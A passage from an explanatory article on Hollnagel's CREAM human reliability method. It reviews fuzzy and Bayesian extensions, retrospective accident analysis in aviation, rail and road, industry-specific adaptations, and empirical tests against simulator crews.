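They then gave the conditions unequal weights, based on judgements about which condition in each pair matters more. The number of simultaneous goals, which was neutral in this accident, received 40% of the total weight. The six bad conditions together received 47%, as much as about four of the nine conditions would have under equal weights. The mode changed to opportunistic and the probability fell to 0.071.

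We can't tell from one crash which number is closer to the truth. But the weights, some of which Marseguerra and colleagues call arbitrary, changed the strongest-mode estimate by a factor of 4.5, which is as large as the difference between scrambled and opportunistic control in the basic method.

### From uncertain ratings to mode probabilities

Kim and colleagues replaced the fixed choice of mode with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from variables to the variables they affect. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it.

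*A data-based comparison of BN-HRA models in assessing human error probability* (Abrishami, Khakzad and Hosseini, 2020) describes a Bayesian network version of CREAM in which each condition has one variable for its level and another for its effect on reliability. Four more variables apply Hollnagel's adjustment rules, and a final variable gives the control mode. An analyst who is unsure about a rating can enter probabilities, such as 70% for "efficient" and 30% for "very efficient", and the network calculates the probability of each mode. If the analyst is certain of every rating, the network should return the same mode as the basic method.

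The final table covers 3⁷ × 2² = 8,748 combinations of effects, because seven conditions can have three effects and the other two can have only two. Some researchers therefore split the conditions into three groups of three.

Kim and colleagues stopped at the mode probabilities. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian modelling for human error probability analysis in CREAM*, also estimated the HEP, which is an average over the modes:

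HEP = sum over the four modes of (probability of the mode × failure probability of the mode)

The night-shift operator is tactical if crew collaboration is very efficient and opportunistic if it is only efficient. If the analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that it is very efficient, the HEP is 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.7 × 0.07 = 0.052.

If more of the ratings are uncertain, the network might return 30% tactical, 60% opportunistic and 10% scrambled. The HEP is then 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.07 + 0.1 × 0.32 = 0.077. Scrambled control contributes about 40% of the total despite its 10% probability, so a small error in that probability has a large effect on the HEP.

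The choice of midpoint matters even more. With ordinary averages of the interval limits (0.05, 0.255 and 0.55) instead of logarithmic midpoints, the same mode probabilities give a failure probability of 0.22, nearly three times as high. Hollnagel's intervals do not determine which average is right.

### What averaging over modes does

As the chance of a very efficient crew falls from 100% to zero, the night-shift operator's HEP rises linearly from 0.01 to 0.07. The HEP no longer jumps at the border between modes, and the result is close to that of a model with no modes. The average across modes is still a sound estimate for a single task if the mode probabilities and midpoints are right. For example, an operator who is tactical on 30% of shifts and opportunistic on the rest would fail about 5% of the time.

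The average is misleading when two failures have to happen together. Suppose an operator is tactical on 90% of shifts and scrambled on 10%, which gives an average HEP of 0.041. A dangerous valve stays open only if the operator fails two separate checks on the same shift. Squaring the average gives 0.0017. But on a scrambled shift the chance of failing both checks is about 0.32 × 0.32 = 0.1, so the true probability over all shifts is about 0.01, about six times the squared average. To account for failures clustering on bad shifts, an analyst would have to carry the mode probabilities through to the end of the risk assessment.

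### A petrochemical control room

Several later versions combine fuzzy and Bayesian methods. In *A fuzzy and Bayesian network CREAM model for human reliability analysis*, Zhou, Wong and colleagues convert ratings for tanker crews into fuzzy memberships and feed them into a Bayesian network. Shirali and colleagues did something similar for four jobs in the Iranian petrochemical plant, using their questionnaire scores and nearly the same overlapping levels as Marseguerra and colleagues.

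Shirali and colleagues' network needs a control mode for each of the 80 cells in Hollnagel's diagram. They read 52 from the diagram and had to work out the other 28. These gaps would be harmless if they were the diagram's 28 impossible cells, which have more than nine conditions in total. But the one missing cell they name has seven improved and two reduced conditions, which add up to nine. That combination could occur, for example on a night shift with too many goals and every other condition at its best.

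Some entries are also hard to reconcile with the diagram. One example rule gives the operator a 50% chance of opportunistic control when all nine conditions reduce reliability, but Hollnagel's diagram puts this case in the scrambled region.

The table shows their mode probabilities, with the HEP recalculated from their own formula beside the one they print.

| Job | Reduced / improved | Tactical | Opportunistic | Scrambled | HEP, recalculated | HEP, printed |
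|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of control | 2 / 1 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.037 | 0.03 |
| Shift supervisor | 2 / 1 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.037 | 0.03 |
| Board operator | 2 / 0 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.04 | 0.059 | 0.08 |
| Outside operator | 3 / 0 | 0.13 | 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.091 | 0.09 |

The board operator has the same counts as the night-shift operator, so this job also falls on the border between tactical and opportunistic control. The basic method forces a choice between 0.01 for tactical control and 0.07 for opportunistic control, while the network gives 0.059. This is an improvement for an analyst who has to rank the four jobs.

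The head of control and the shift supervisor still get the same result, although different conditions are bad in each job. The network smooths the counting of conditions, but its results still depend mostly on the counts.

Shirali and colleagues regard their method as partly validated because its most likely control mode matches the one the basic method gives. Their network takes its rules from the basic method, so the agreement mainly shows that they built the network correctly.

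### A fire in a chemical store

Abbassinia, Kalatpour and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Human Error Assessment in Emergency Using Fuzzy Bayesian CREAM*, applied a combined fuzzy and Bayesian version to emergencies in the petrochemical industry. A panel of safety experts scored a fire in a chemical storage unit highest among the emergencies, and the researchers analysed eight tasks in the response to it. They kept seven of CREAM's nine performance conditions and weighted them by expert judgement.

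Without the weights, the HEPs ranged from 0.006 to 0.017. The highest were for preparing to extinguish the fire, which includes isolating the area, and for coordinating the response teams. With the weights, every task had an HEP of 0.005 or 0.006 and was at least 96% tactical. Abbassinia and colleagues prefer the weighted version because it better reflects working conditions, but it removes almost all the differences a manager could use to decide where to act. They also attribute the two highest HEPs to lack of time, yet available time has only 6% of the weight, compared with 27% for the organisation.

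The method of converting mode shares into a single failure probability also affects this result. Before weighting, preparing to extinguish the fire was 55% tactical and 45% opportunistic. Averaging the geometric midpoints of the two modes' failure-probability ranges, weighted by these shares, gives 0.037, about twice the published 0.017.

The model is dynamic in that analysts can quickly recalculate the HEP for each task, but the published results do not follow the responders as the fire develops. Hirose and Sawaragi come closer to tracking people over time in a simulation of pharmacists dispensing drugs. Each step has its own fuzzy CREAM model, but all the steps share one set of condition scores, and the results feed back into those scores. If a step's failure probability doubles, the scores halve, which makes the next failure more likely.

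This resembles the feedback in COCOM, where a mistake uses up time and so weakens control. The strength of the feedback is an assumption, though. Oddly, when they adjust a condition for dependence, they replace its score with the average of the related conditions' scores, so its own score no longer counts.

### Tests against people's performance

Fuzzy and Bayesian versions produce numbers with two or three significant figures, but almost all derive them from Hollnagel's intervals, which he presented as plausible values. The intervals also limit the results. An average of the intervals' logarithmic midpoints can never exceed 0.32, however bad the conditions are, whereas the extended method gives the night-shift operator a 0.48 probability of a faulty diagnosis.

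Abrishami and colleagues compared a Bayesian CREAM with 129 records from a simulated evacuation of an offshore platform. Participants failed if they took too long to reach the lifeboats, spent too long retracing their steps, or were injured by a hazard. The table includes a Bayesian version of SPAR-H and a network that learned its probabilities from the records.

| Task | Observed failures | Bayesian CREAM | Bayesian SPAR-H | Network learned from the records |
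|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuation | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Backtracking | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Exposure to hazard | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.57 | 0.17 |

CREAM gives all three tasks the same probability because it still doesn't take the task into account. The comparison also puts CREAM at a disadvantage in other ways. The records covered only three conditions, so the researchers gave every level of the other six an equal probability. The study also counted missing a time limit as a failure, which is not quite what Hollnagel meant by the term. The researchers warn against applying the results to the original methods. The learned network also had an advantage because it was tested on the records it had learned from.

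More recently, Cao, Jin and Fu (2025) tested the modes instead of failure rates in *A new hybrid inference model for human performance reliability prediction*. They asked construction workers in Singapore to rate their own working conditions and kept 35 valid answers. Four site managers and safety staff watched the workers for three weeks and assigned each a control mode. The researchers then merged the modes into effective control (strategic or tactical) and ineffective control (opportunistic or scrambled).

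Fuzzy CREAM classified 69% of the workers correctly, but only because it rated all of them as effective. A combined fuzzy and Bayesian version classified 71% correctly. It identified 9% (one of eleven) of the ineffective workers, whom a safety manager most needs to find.

Cao and colleagues' own model first groups workers with similar ratings and then learns from the data which mode each group tends to be in. It classified 89% of the workers correctly and recognised 82% of the ineffective ones. Each prediction was for a worker left out of the training data, but 35 people on one campus is a small sample. The published shares of the four modes put most workers in the ineffective group, but the accuracy figures imply that most were not in it, so at least one set of figures must be wrong. The supervisors also judged how workers behaved rather than how often they failed.

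Cao and colleagues argue that earlier combined versions are weak because nobody checks them against independent evidence, their structure comes straight from CREAM's rules, and experts supply their probabilities. Morais (2020), in *Analysis and estimation of human errors*, addresses the last problem by estimating error probabilities from investigation reports on major accidents. These reports reflect real working conditions better than simulators do, but they leave out the many times people worked under the same conditions and nothing went wrong.

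## How is CREAM used to explain an accident after the event?

Investigators use CREAM's backward search to explain an accident. They start from the failure and use tables of possible causes to trace what led to it. CREAM's basic and extended methods instead start from the working conditions and estimate how likely a failure is.

Hollnagel took two of CREAM's terms from biology. An organism's phenotype is its observable features, and its genotype is the genetic make-up that helps produce them. In CREAM, the phenotype is the visible form of an erroneous action, and the genotypes are the causes of that action. If a driver brakes too late, the lateness is the phenotype, and the genotypes might include fatigue, a distraction or a badly placed sign. Investigators usually can't observe the genotypes, so they infer them from interviews, recordings and the scene.

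*State Misinterpretation in Flight Crew Behaviour* (Baxter, 2000) lists the eight phenotypes, or error modes, and the forms each can take. Hollnagel sorts the phenotypes into the four groups in the first column.

| Group | Error mode | Forms |
|---|---|---|
| Action at the wrong time | Timing | Too early, too late, omitted |
| | Duration | Too long, too short |
| Action of the wrong type | Force | Too much, too little |
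| | Distance | Too far, too short |
| | Speed | Too fast, too slow |
| | Direction | Wrong direction, wrong type of movement |
| Action on the wrong object | Object | Neighbouring, similar or unrelated object |
| Action in the wrong place | Sequence | Step left out, repeated, reversed or wrong; skip forwards or backwards |

The same four groups appear in the extended method as types of execution failure. The causes have their own classification, with 14 tables in three groups:

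| Group | Tables of causes |
|---|---|
| Person | Observation; interpretation; planning; temporary states, such as distraction; permanent traits, such as a cognitive bias |
| Technology | Equipment failure; procedures; temporary interface problems; permanent interface problems |
| Organisation | Communication; organisation; training; ambient conditions, such as the weather; working conditions, such as excessive demands |

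### The backward search

The analyst works from the error mode towards its causes:

1. Describe the context by rating the nine conditions. This narrows down the likely errors and causes, but the analyst does not use it to select a control mode.
2. Choose the error mode that best describes what went wrong.
3. Look up the antecedents (possible causes) that the tables list for that error mode, and choose one that fits the evidence.
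4. Treat the chosen antecedent as a new consequence, and look up its own antecedents.
5. Repeat step 4 until a stop rule applies.

The stop rules depend on two kinds of antecedent. A general antecedent, such as "faulty diagnosis", has its own entry in another table, so the search continues there. A specific antecedent, such as "noise", is a concrete circumstance with no entry of its own, so the search stops. It also stops if the tables list no antecedents or if none of those listed fits the evidence. The entries for observation failures, which Baxter adapts from Hollnagel's book, show both kinds:

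| Consequence | General antecedents (continue) | Specific antecedents (stop) |
|---|---|---|
| Observation missed | Equipment failure, faulty diagnosis, inadequate plan, functional impairment, inattention | Information overload, noise, multiple signals, parallax |
| False observation | Fatigue, distraction | None |
| Wrong identification | Distraction, missing information, faulty diagnosis, mislabelling | Ambiguous symbols or signals, habit or expectancy, wrong information, information overload |

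The search is recursive because the analyst looks for the causes of each cause found. Suppose an operator missed a reading because of a faulty diagnosis. The analyst then looks up "faulty diagnosis" in the interpretation table to find what caused it. One failure can have several causes, each with causes of its own, so the search usually produces a tree of causes.

No table is always closer to the root of an accident than another, because thinking has no fixed order in COCOM. A missed reading can lead to a wrong diagnosis, and an operator who has settled on a wrong diagnosis may overlook a reading that contradicts it. The tables allow for both. Neither of CREAM's calculations uses this information about how one failure leads to another.

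A search that jumps between tables is hard to follow on paper. According to Hollnagel, keeping track of an analysis was a practical problem from the start, and early hypertext versions only partly solved it. The CREAM Navigator, which Serwy developed with Esa Rantanen at the University of Illinois, helps with both accident investigation and prediction.

### A late descent

Baxter used CREAM to study cases in which a flight crew acted, or failed to act, because they wrongly believed their aircraft was in a normal state. The data came from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, a database of incidents that pilots and air traffic controllers report voluntarily.

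In one report, an aircraft was cruising at 29,000 feet on its way to Philadelphia when air traffic control told the crew to descend to 25,000 feet by a certain waypoint. The crew calculated how much distance the descent would need, then became absorbed in other duties. Just as they noticed their position, the controller asked them to start down. They realised they would miss the target by a mile or two, but the controller gave them a new one and the flight continued without further trouble.

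| Step | Entry | Evidence in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Error mode | Action at the wrong time: too late | The crew started down too late to reach 25,000 feet by the waypoint |
| Antecedent of the late action | Distraction (a temporary state of the person) | The crew were preoccupied |
| Antecedent of the distraction | Competing task (a specific antecedent) | They were busy with cockpit procedures and duties |

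The search stops at "competing task" because it is a specific antecedent.

Another analyst could reasonably have put "observation missed" between the late action and the distraction, because the crew also failed to monitor their distance from the descent point. Both versions fit the report, but only the second would add to the count of missed observations in a large study.

The chain also doesn't explain why the cockpit duties came up just before a descent. The airline's procedures may have scheduled them then, which would be an organisational cause, but the crew's short account doesn't mention this. A full accident inquiry might have traced the chain further.

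### Patterns across 493 aviation incidents

Baxter coded 493 such reports from expert pilots, covering January 1996 to April 1997. The reports were too short for him to describe the context, so he skipped that step. His software listed only the antecedents the tables allowed for each consequence. He also adapted the tables to aviation, for example by counting a climb or descent that went too far as an error of distance. In all, he added four general consequents and 36 specific ones.

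The 493 incidents contained 510 error modes, because 16 incidents had more than one. Distance was the most common, with 169, followed by timing and duration, with 128. Force never occurred, perhaps because a pilot who pushes a control too hard usually notices and corrects it at once.

The next table shows four of the mistaken beliefs Baxter analysed. Each chain is one path from an error mode back to a cause, and an incident can have several chains.

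| What the crew wrongly believed | Chains | Most common error mode | Most common causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ground crew had cleared them to push back from the gate | 21 | Wrong time or duration (20) | Communication failure (11) |
| They had not yet reached the point on the ground where they had to act | 37 | Wrong distance (36) | Observation missed (17), inadequate workplace layout (8) |
| They were still climbing to their assigned altitude | 50 | Wrong distance (43) | Distraction (33), observation missed (32), competing task (23) |
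| They were flying the route they had been given | 76 | Wrong time or duration (23) | Observation missed (22), inadequate plan (20) |

In the first three rows, the error mode follows almost directly from the mistaken belief. For example, a crew who think they are still below their assigned altitude will naturally climb past it. The causes are more informative because they suggest different remedies. Distraction accounts for many of the missed altitudes, but on the ground, 14 chains involved signs or markings that were hard to find or read. An airport could fix those without changing anything about the pilots.

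Baxter concludes that better management of the crew's own actions could have prevented most of the incidents. But flight crews wrote the reports, and they know more about their own distractions than about decisions their airline made months earlier, so the data may understate organisational causes.

### Trains and signals

The choice of error mode is not always obvious, because speed, distance and time are physically related. Baxter recounts an example from Hollnagel's book, a 1995 accident on the New York subway. A train passed a red light and ran into the train ahead, killing the driver and injuring 54 passengers. The automatic brakes should have stopped it in time. An analyst could choose "too fast" or "too far", but "too far" fits better, because the collision happened when the train covered the whole distance between the signal and the train in front. It also leads more naturally to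 the signals, whereas "too fast" might have led an analyst to ask about the driver. Engineers had spaced the signals using stopping distances calculated in 1918, and nobody had updated them as trains and traffic changed.

In Norway, Nordbakke and Sagberg (2007) tested CREAM on six cases in which a train passed a stop signal. They suggested ways to adapt the method to railways and recommended more standardised signal positions and better communication between drivers and the traffic control centre.

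A later study by Phillips and Sagberg, *Helping train drivers pass signals safely*, combined the causal chains from ten incidents in which a driver overlooked a signal. In the typical case, the situation was unusual and placed high demands on the driver, who relied on expectations formed in normal running. A driver who has met a green signal at the same spot hundreds of times may expect green again. In an accompanying survey, 83% of drivers considered such routine assumptions an important safety issue. Phillips and Sagberg recommend that the railway find ways to challenge the expectations of drivers who repeatedly see unchanging signals.

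### DREAM and BREAM

The Driving Reliability and Error Analysis Method (DREAM) adapts CREAM to road accidents. Mikael Ljung Aust developed the first version in 2002 to support the design of systems that help drivers avoid accidents. *Manual for DREAM Version 3.2* (Ljung Aust, Habibovic and colleagues, 2012) lists six phenotypes (timing, speed, distance, direction, force and object) and more than 50 general genotypes. The analyst draws a separate chart for each road user, because each had their own reasons for failing to adapt in time.

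The phenotype describes the moment when the driver lost control in terms of time, space and energy. Ljung Aust and colleagues hope this makes it easier to avoid arguing about who was at fault. Choosing a phenotype can still require judgement. For example, a driver might overtake at 160 km/h near the top of a hill, where the limit is 110, and hit an oncoming car. The clear stretch of road was too short, but drivers learn not to overtake without a clear view, so the manual recommends "too early". A poor choice has little effect on the rest of the analysis, because every phenotype in DREAM 3.2 links to the same genotypes.

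The developers of early versions of DREAM did not base the links between causes on published research. A later review, *Dream 3.0. Documentation of references supporting the links in the classification scheme* (2008), looked for research that supported them. An analyst may use a link only if evidence from the particular accident supports it. In SafetyNet, a European road safety project, investigators collected this evidence at or near the scene and by interviewing people involved in the crash, as Fagerlind, Bjorkman and colleagues describe in *Development of an In-depth European Accident Causation Database*.

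Analysts with the same evidence should identify the same causes. In *The intercoder agreement when using the Driving Reliability and Error Analysis Method*, seven coders from different European countries analysed the same four accidents with DREAM 3.0. Their average agreement was 83% for genotypes (range 74% to 94%) and 78% for phenotypes (range 57% to 100%).

Surprisingly, the coders agreed slightly less about the visible error than about its hidden causes, perhaps because timing, speed and distance overlap. The 2012 manual suggests phenotypes for common types of crash, which should make the choice of phenotype more consistent. Four accidents are a small sample, and all the coders worked from the same descriptions. In practice, two investigators might ask a driver different questions and so collect different evidence.

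Baxter had nobody available with the right expertise to check his coding, so he recoded 25 reports himself about a year later and matched his original coding 94.5% of the time. This suggests he applied the scheme consistently, but another analyst might have chosen different chains.

A version for maritime accidents is called BREAM, with the B standing for a ship's bridge.

### Causes without probabilities

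Ljung Aust and colleagues point out that there are endless ways to explain a crash, so any method has to limit the causes analysts consider. They recommend keeping only factors that the project could influence. If a project cannot influence traffic laws, for example, its analysts need not investigate whether a missing law contributed. This is sensible for designing remedies, but the results will not include any cause left off the list.

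Baxter left correct actions out of the tables because almost any correct action can come before almost any other action, so including them would link nearly everything to everything else. He notes that omitting them makes the remaining links look more strongly causal than Hollnagel intended.

Hindsight also affects the choice of links. According to *Retrospective Analysis*, from the website of Hollnagel's later method FRAM, people usually call an earlier event a cause if the accident would not have happened without it. Many ordinary events pass this test. The late descent would not have happened if the controller had not asked for one, but nobody would call that request a mistake.

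A chain of causes may be the wrong kind of explanation for a complicated accident. *Study on developments in accident investigation methods* (2008), a Swedish survey, sorts methods by how tightly the parts of a system depend on one another and how easy the system is to understand. It places nuclear power among the tightly connected, hard-to-understand systems, which need methods such as FRAM. But most incidents the industry investigates are simpler, and the survey describes CREAM as suitable for those.

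The backward search also doesn't show how likely a failure is. Suppose distraction contributes to two thirds of the cases in which crews climb past their assigned altitude. If crews are distracted during 10% of all climbs, distracted crews make this mistake about 18 times as often as the others. If they are distracted during two thirds of all climbs, distraction makes no difference to the failure rate. We can't tell from incident reports which is true, because crews don't file a report when they are distracted and still level off correctly. Similarly, to turn the causes of the ten Norwegian signal incidents into probabilities, Phillips and Sagberg would also need to know how often drivers saw the signal in time under equally unusual and demanding conditions.

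## How have other industries changed the nine conditions?

Hollnagel had industrial control rooms in mind when he wrote the nine conditions, and some fit other workplaces poorly. A control-room operator works indoors at fixed displays with colleagues nearby, while an officer on a ship's bridge has to deal with wind, fishing boats and a rolling deck. Wu and colleagues argue in their study of a Chinese steelworks that conditions from the nuclear industry cannot fully describe metallurgical work.

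In CREAM, a workplace feature that isn't on the list of conditions cannot affect the result, so a poor fit matters a great deal. Guo and Suo drew up their own nine factors for a Boeing 737 crew. They added ground support and split procedures into quality and quantity, but dropped the number of goals and the time of day. A landing at three in the morning therefore has the same failure probability as one at noon, unless the analyst accounts for tiredness under another factor.

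### Ships

*An enhanced CREAM with stakeholder-graded protocols for tanker shipping safety application* (Zhou, Wong and colleagues, 2017) replaces the nine conditions with eight that describe work on board a tanker. Experts and seafarers graded how much each condition matters. The researchers converted the grades into weights with a fuzzy form of the analytic hierarchy process, in which people compare the items on a list two at a time. They then estimated failure probabilities for five seafarers and found them consistent with the original CREAM. But this agreement is weak support for the new conditions if the original ones suit tankers badly.

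Researchers can also keep a condition but split it into parts. *Quantitative human reliability assessment in Marine Engineering Operations* splits the adequacy of the organisation, so an analyst can judge several specific features of a company instead of choosing one broad label.

In *A new hybrid approach to human error probability quantification*, Xi, Yang and colleagues (2017) kept all nine conditions but gave them unequal weights. They studied how an officer on watch avoids a collision in the coastal waters off Shanghai. In their scenario, the ship's bridge is small and its air conditioning has failed, traffic is heavy, and the officer is a little tired from preparing the ship for sea at midnight.

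A captain with 18 years at sea and a professor of marine risk who had served for a year as a chief mate both scored, from 0 to 3, how strongly each condition affects each of the others. For each condition, the researchers added its influence on the others to their influence on it, including indirect influence. They made the weights proportional to these totals and scaled them to average 1.

| Condition | Influence on others | Influence from others | Weight |
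|---|---|---|---|
| Available time | 0.13 | 1.45 | 1.77 |
| Organisation | 1.39 | 0 | 1.55 |
| Working conditions | 0.59 | 0.80 | 1.55 |
| Number of goals | 0.27 | 0.73 | 1.11 |
| Interface | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.95 |
| Training | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| Procedures | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Crew collaboration | 0 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Time of day | 0.39 | 0 | 0.43 |

Available time has the largest weight, but over 90% of that weight comes from the influence of other conditions on it. The experts never judged how much a shortage of time raises the chance of an error. Time of day has the smallest weight because no other condition affects it and it directly affects only two others. Its weight would be just as small even if night work caused most collisions. The experts also scored only the links that Hollnagel had drawn between the conditions, so much of the pattern comes from him.

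In the Shanghai scenario, the weights made almost no difference. They raised the net score from 0.93 to 0.99, which lowers the failure probabilities by about 4%. (The scores aren't whole numbers because the experts could split a rating between levels.)

Xi and colleagues converted the score into a probability using an exponential curve between the outer limits of Hollnagel's intervals, 0.00005 for the best possible conditions and 1 for the worst. They used this curve to scale the nominal probability of each failure in the task. The results range from 0.0016 for a badly executed change of course or speed to 0.108 for misjudging the risk of collision. But the curve gives only 0.002 for the task as a whole, about 50 times lower than the estimate for that one misjudgement, so the basic and extended methods still conflict after the adaptation.

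Unusually for a CREAM study, Xi and colleagues compared an estimate with recorded errors. Over a year in the same waters, there were 2,688 occasions on which an officer could have failed to keep a continuous lookout or used the navigational aids inadequately. Officers made 81 such errors, a rate of 0.030. The estimate for each of the two errors is 0.038, which the researchers consider fairly good agreement.

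The recorded rate covers both errors together, though. If they are independent, the estimated chance of making at least one is 0.074, about two and a half times the recorded rate. That is still close for a field whose estimates span several powers of ten, but the comparison covers only one set of conditions. It also can't show whether the weights are right, because they barely changed the estimate.

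### Railways

Wu and colleagues report that Chen, Liu and Qin (2020) had experts rate the conditions for operating high-speed trains, then calculated the weights with the analytic network process. This method resembles the one in the tanker study but allows the conditions to affect one another.

Different studies can give the same condition very different weights. The number of simultaneous goals received 40% of the total weight in Marseguerra and colleagues' analysis of a commuter train crash, but 12% in the Shanghai study. Available time received 20% in the Shanghai study, but 6% in Abbassinia and colleagues' study of a fire in a chemical store. Some of this difference may reflect the jobs, since a collision at sea leaves little time to act, and some probably comes from whom the researchers asked and how. The Shanghai experts judged how conditions affect one another, while the train crash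 study used judgements of which of two conditions matters more.

### A steelworks

Wu and colleagues kept the nine conditions and weighted them equally, but wrote new rules for rating them at a steelworks. They divided each condition into several factors that experts could assess for each job. The failure probabilities for the 13 jobs range from 0.0016, for the operator who blows argon into the converter, to 0.051, for the operator who measures the temperature of the metal and takes samples. The most likely control mode is opportunistic for the sampling operator and tactical for the other 12 jobs.

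Wu and colleagues chose these jobs because the hot, complex environment around molten metal makes errors more likely. Surprisingly, the experts' ratings of working conditions don't place any of the 13 jobs even partly in the "incompatible" level, and six are closer to "advantageous" than to "compatible". The experts may have been comparing each job with what is normal at a steelworks. If so, "compatible" describes a much harsher place there than in a control room but has the same effect on the failure probability, so an analyst could not use the probabilities to compare the two industries.

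Wu and colleagues' explanation for the sampling operator's high failure probability also conflicts with the ratings. The experts' scores put the interface 90% and the procedures 70% in the "inappropriate" level, but the researchers mainly blame the operator for standing in the wrong position, not following standard practice and not wearing all the protective equipment. Hollnagel wanted analysts to look for the conditions behind such actions. The researchers come closer to this when they set the operator's mode to tactical and work backwards through their network to the conditions. Procedures then change the most, so the researchers recommend training in operating and emergency procedures.

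As evidence for the model, Wu and colleagues report that its ranking of the jobs follows nearly the same trend as monthly error counts at one company. They don't publish the counts, so readers can't check how close the match is. They also show that the results for two jobs are inside the basic method's intervals, but this test is as weak as the similar one by Shirali and colleagues.

### Chemical spills on the road

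Jiang and colleagues mainly renamed the conditions when they adapted them for emergency crews at chemical spills. Procedures became "pre-planning", the number of goals became the "feature of emergency goals", and the time of day became "operation time". They kept Hollnagel's levels and weights.

Their main innovation was to take the ratings from accident reports instead of a panel. They judged each of their 54 accidents against a Chinese standard for commanding emergency rescues. For the initial handling of an accident, they rated the organisation as very efficient in 16 cases, efficient in 30 and inefficient in 8, and took the average, "efficient". Using accident reports ties the ratings to real events, but averaging them removes the variation between accidents, so a crew with an inefficient organisation receives the same probability as every other crew.

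The average ratings are hard to believe for the first minutes after a crash. They describe a highly experienced, very efficient crew with adequate time. But before rescuers arrive, the people already at the scene have to respond, and Jiang and colleagues say these people's mental and physical state makes errors likely. The published weights for all 24 emergency activities also match this one set of ratings, so the conditions don't seem to distinguish one activity from another.

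For these ratings, averaging the weights slightly raises the probability of a missed action, whereas multiplying them would give 0.8 and lower the probability from 0.03 to 0.024.

The likely copying error in their nominal probabilities may also have changed their main recommendation, that managers should give priority to the initial handling and the final clean-up, which have the highest failure probability, 0.033. With a nominal value of 0.07 instead of 0.007, reconnaissance and environmental monitoring would both have a failure probability of 0.076 and rank highest.

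### Reading radiographs

The French study of weld inspectors was done in the nuclear industry, but inspecting welds is very different from running a control room. Larouzee and colleagues began with a weld that inspectors had radiographed three times. Five qualified people had interpreted the films, six times in all, and none had recorded a crack. In 2016, 13 months after the last inspection, the plant found steam leaking from the weld. When specialists reread the old films, they found a mark 70 mm long.

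The inspectors involved refused to be interviewed, so the researchers studied normal inspection work instead. They used observations, interviews and five focus groups to rewrite the conditions in terms that inspectors would recognise. "Working conditions" became the state of the interpretation room, including its darkness, temperature and the noise of the fans that cool the light boxes. The number of goals became mainly the number and variety of welds to interpret.

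Their list has eight conditions because organisation is no longer a separate one. Parts of organisation, such as pressure to finish when a shutdown is running late or clients standing behind the interpreter, appear under other headings.

Larouzee and colleagues also changed the effect of some levels. In Hollnagel's table, night work always reduces reliability. In theirs, a night in the middle of the week improves it, because the plant is calm and fewer people are working nearby. A night at the beginning or end of the week reduces it, partly because inspectors often drive long distances to and from the plant. This is the clearest case in these studies of local knowledge contradicting Hollnagel's table. However, the researchers cite no error counts showing that inspectors miss fewer cracks on midweek nights, and they also mention fatigue as a risk of night work.

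The researchers had experts assign each step of the inspection to cognitive functions, and concluded that reading a radiograph involves surprisingly little interpretation. (Their summary gives 31 steps, but the full analysis has 60.) The small share of interpretation may partly reflect how the experts assigned the steps. In the published extract, which covers checks on film quality, they classified every step as observation, planning or execution. Hollnagel's table of activities lists checking under both observation and interpretation, so using it would have given interpretation a larger share.

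Larouzee and colleagues publish only the nominal probabilities for these steps, without adjusting them for the conditions. The project's partners decided that discussing human and organisational factors with inspectors was more useful than refining the numbers. Plant operators have used the adapted method to prepare inspections and to decide what supervisors should check. For these uses, the list only has to draw attention to the right features of the work, so Hollnagel's probabilities don't need to be accurate.

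### Eight conditions in a diagram for nine

Changing the list of conditions affects the rest of the basic method, because Hollnagel drew the borders between control modes for nine conditions. Larouzee and colleagues keep the control modes and their intervals, and say the general principles still apply. But at most eight of their conditions can reduce reliability and at most six can improve it, compared with nine and seven in the original.

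Suppose an inspector has too many films to interpret and too little time, and works for a deficient organisation, while everything else is neutral. On Hollnagel's list, three conditions reduce reliability, so the inspector's control mode is opportunistic. The French list doesn't count organisation separately, so only two conditions reduce reliability, and the inspector is on the border between opportunistic and tactical control. If the analyst chooses the tactical mode, the highest failure probability falls from 0.5 to 0.1, although the work hasn't changed.

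Weighting the conditions causes a similar problem. In the Shanghai study, a lasting shortage of time counts for about four times as much as night work, but the curve that turns the score into a probability still runs between the limits Hollnagel set for equally weighted conditions. Neither Xi and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues used failure counts to set new limits or borders for their industry. That would require a record like the Shanghai one, but covering many combinations of conditions, with enough errors under each to estimate a rate.

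## How well has CREAM predicted what real crews do?

CREAM's most direct test was the International HRA Empirical Study, in which teams of analysts used different HRA methods to predict how licensed crews would handle accidents in a nuclear power plant simulator. A separate group of experts compared the predictions with what the crews did. *The International HRA Empirical Study* (US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2014), the final report, evaluates each method. Bye, Lois and colleagues (2011) give detailed results for one type of accident in *International HRA Empirical Study*, and Dang, Forester and colleagues (2014) cover the other in a later volume.

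### Fourteen crews, four accidents

The Halden Reactor Project in Norway ran the experiment in 2006. Fourteen crews licensed to operate pressurised-water reactors each worked through a simple and a complicated version of two accidents.

The first was a ruptured tube in a steam generator, where hot water from the reactor flows through thin tubes and boils a separate supply of water. When a tube breaks, reactor water leaks into the steam side. The crew has to identify and isolate the damaged generator, cool the reactor, lower its pressure, and stop the emergency pumps that inject water. In the complicated version, a steam pipe breaks at the same moment, and the crew loses the radiation indicators that would normally point to the ruptured tube.

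Later in the complicated version, a relief valve stayed partly open, and crews had five minutes to stop the leak by closing a second valve. The indicator correctly showed the relief valve as open for half the crews and wrongly showed it as closed for the other half, much as a light misled operators at Three Mile Island.

The second accident was a total loss of the water supply to the steam generators, which forces the crew to cool the reactor directly by opening relief valves and starting the injection pumps, a procedure called bleed and feed. The study defined two actions for each version: starting bleed and feed before the steam generators boil dry, and starting it within 25 minutes of that point. The rule is to start when the water level falls below 12% in two of the three generators. In the complicated version, two of the three level indicators stuck slightly above 12% while the real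 level fell to zero, so a crew that followed the rule literally would never start. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* reports ten observations of each version, and no crew missed both deadlines in any of them.

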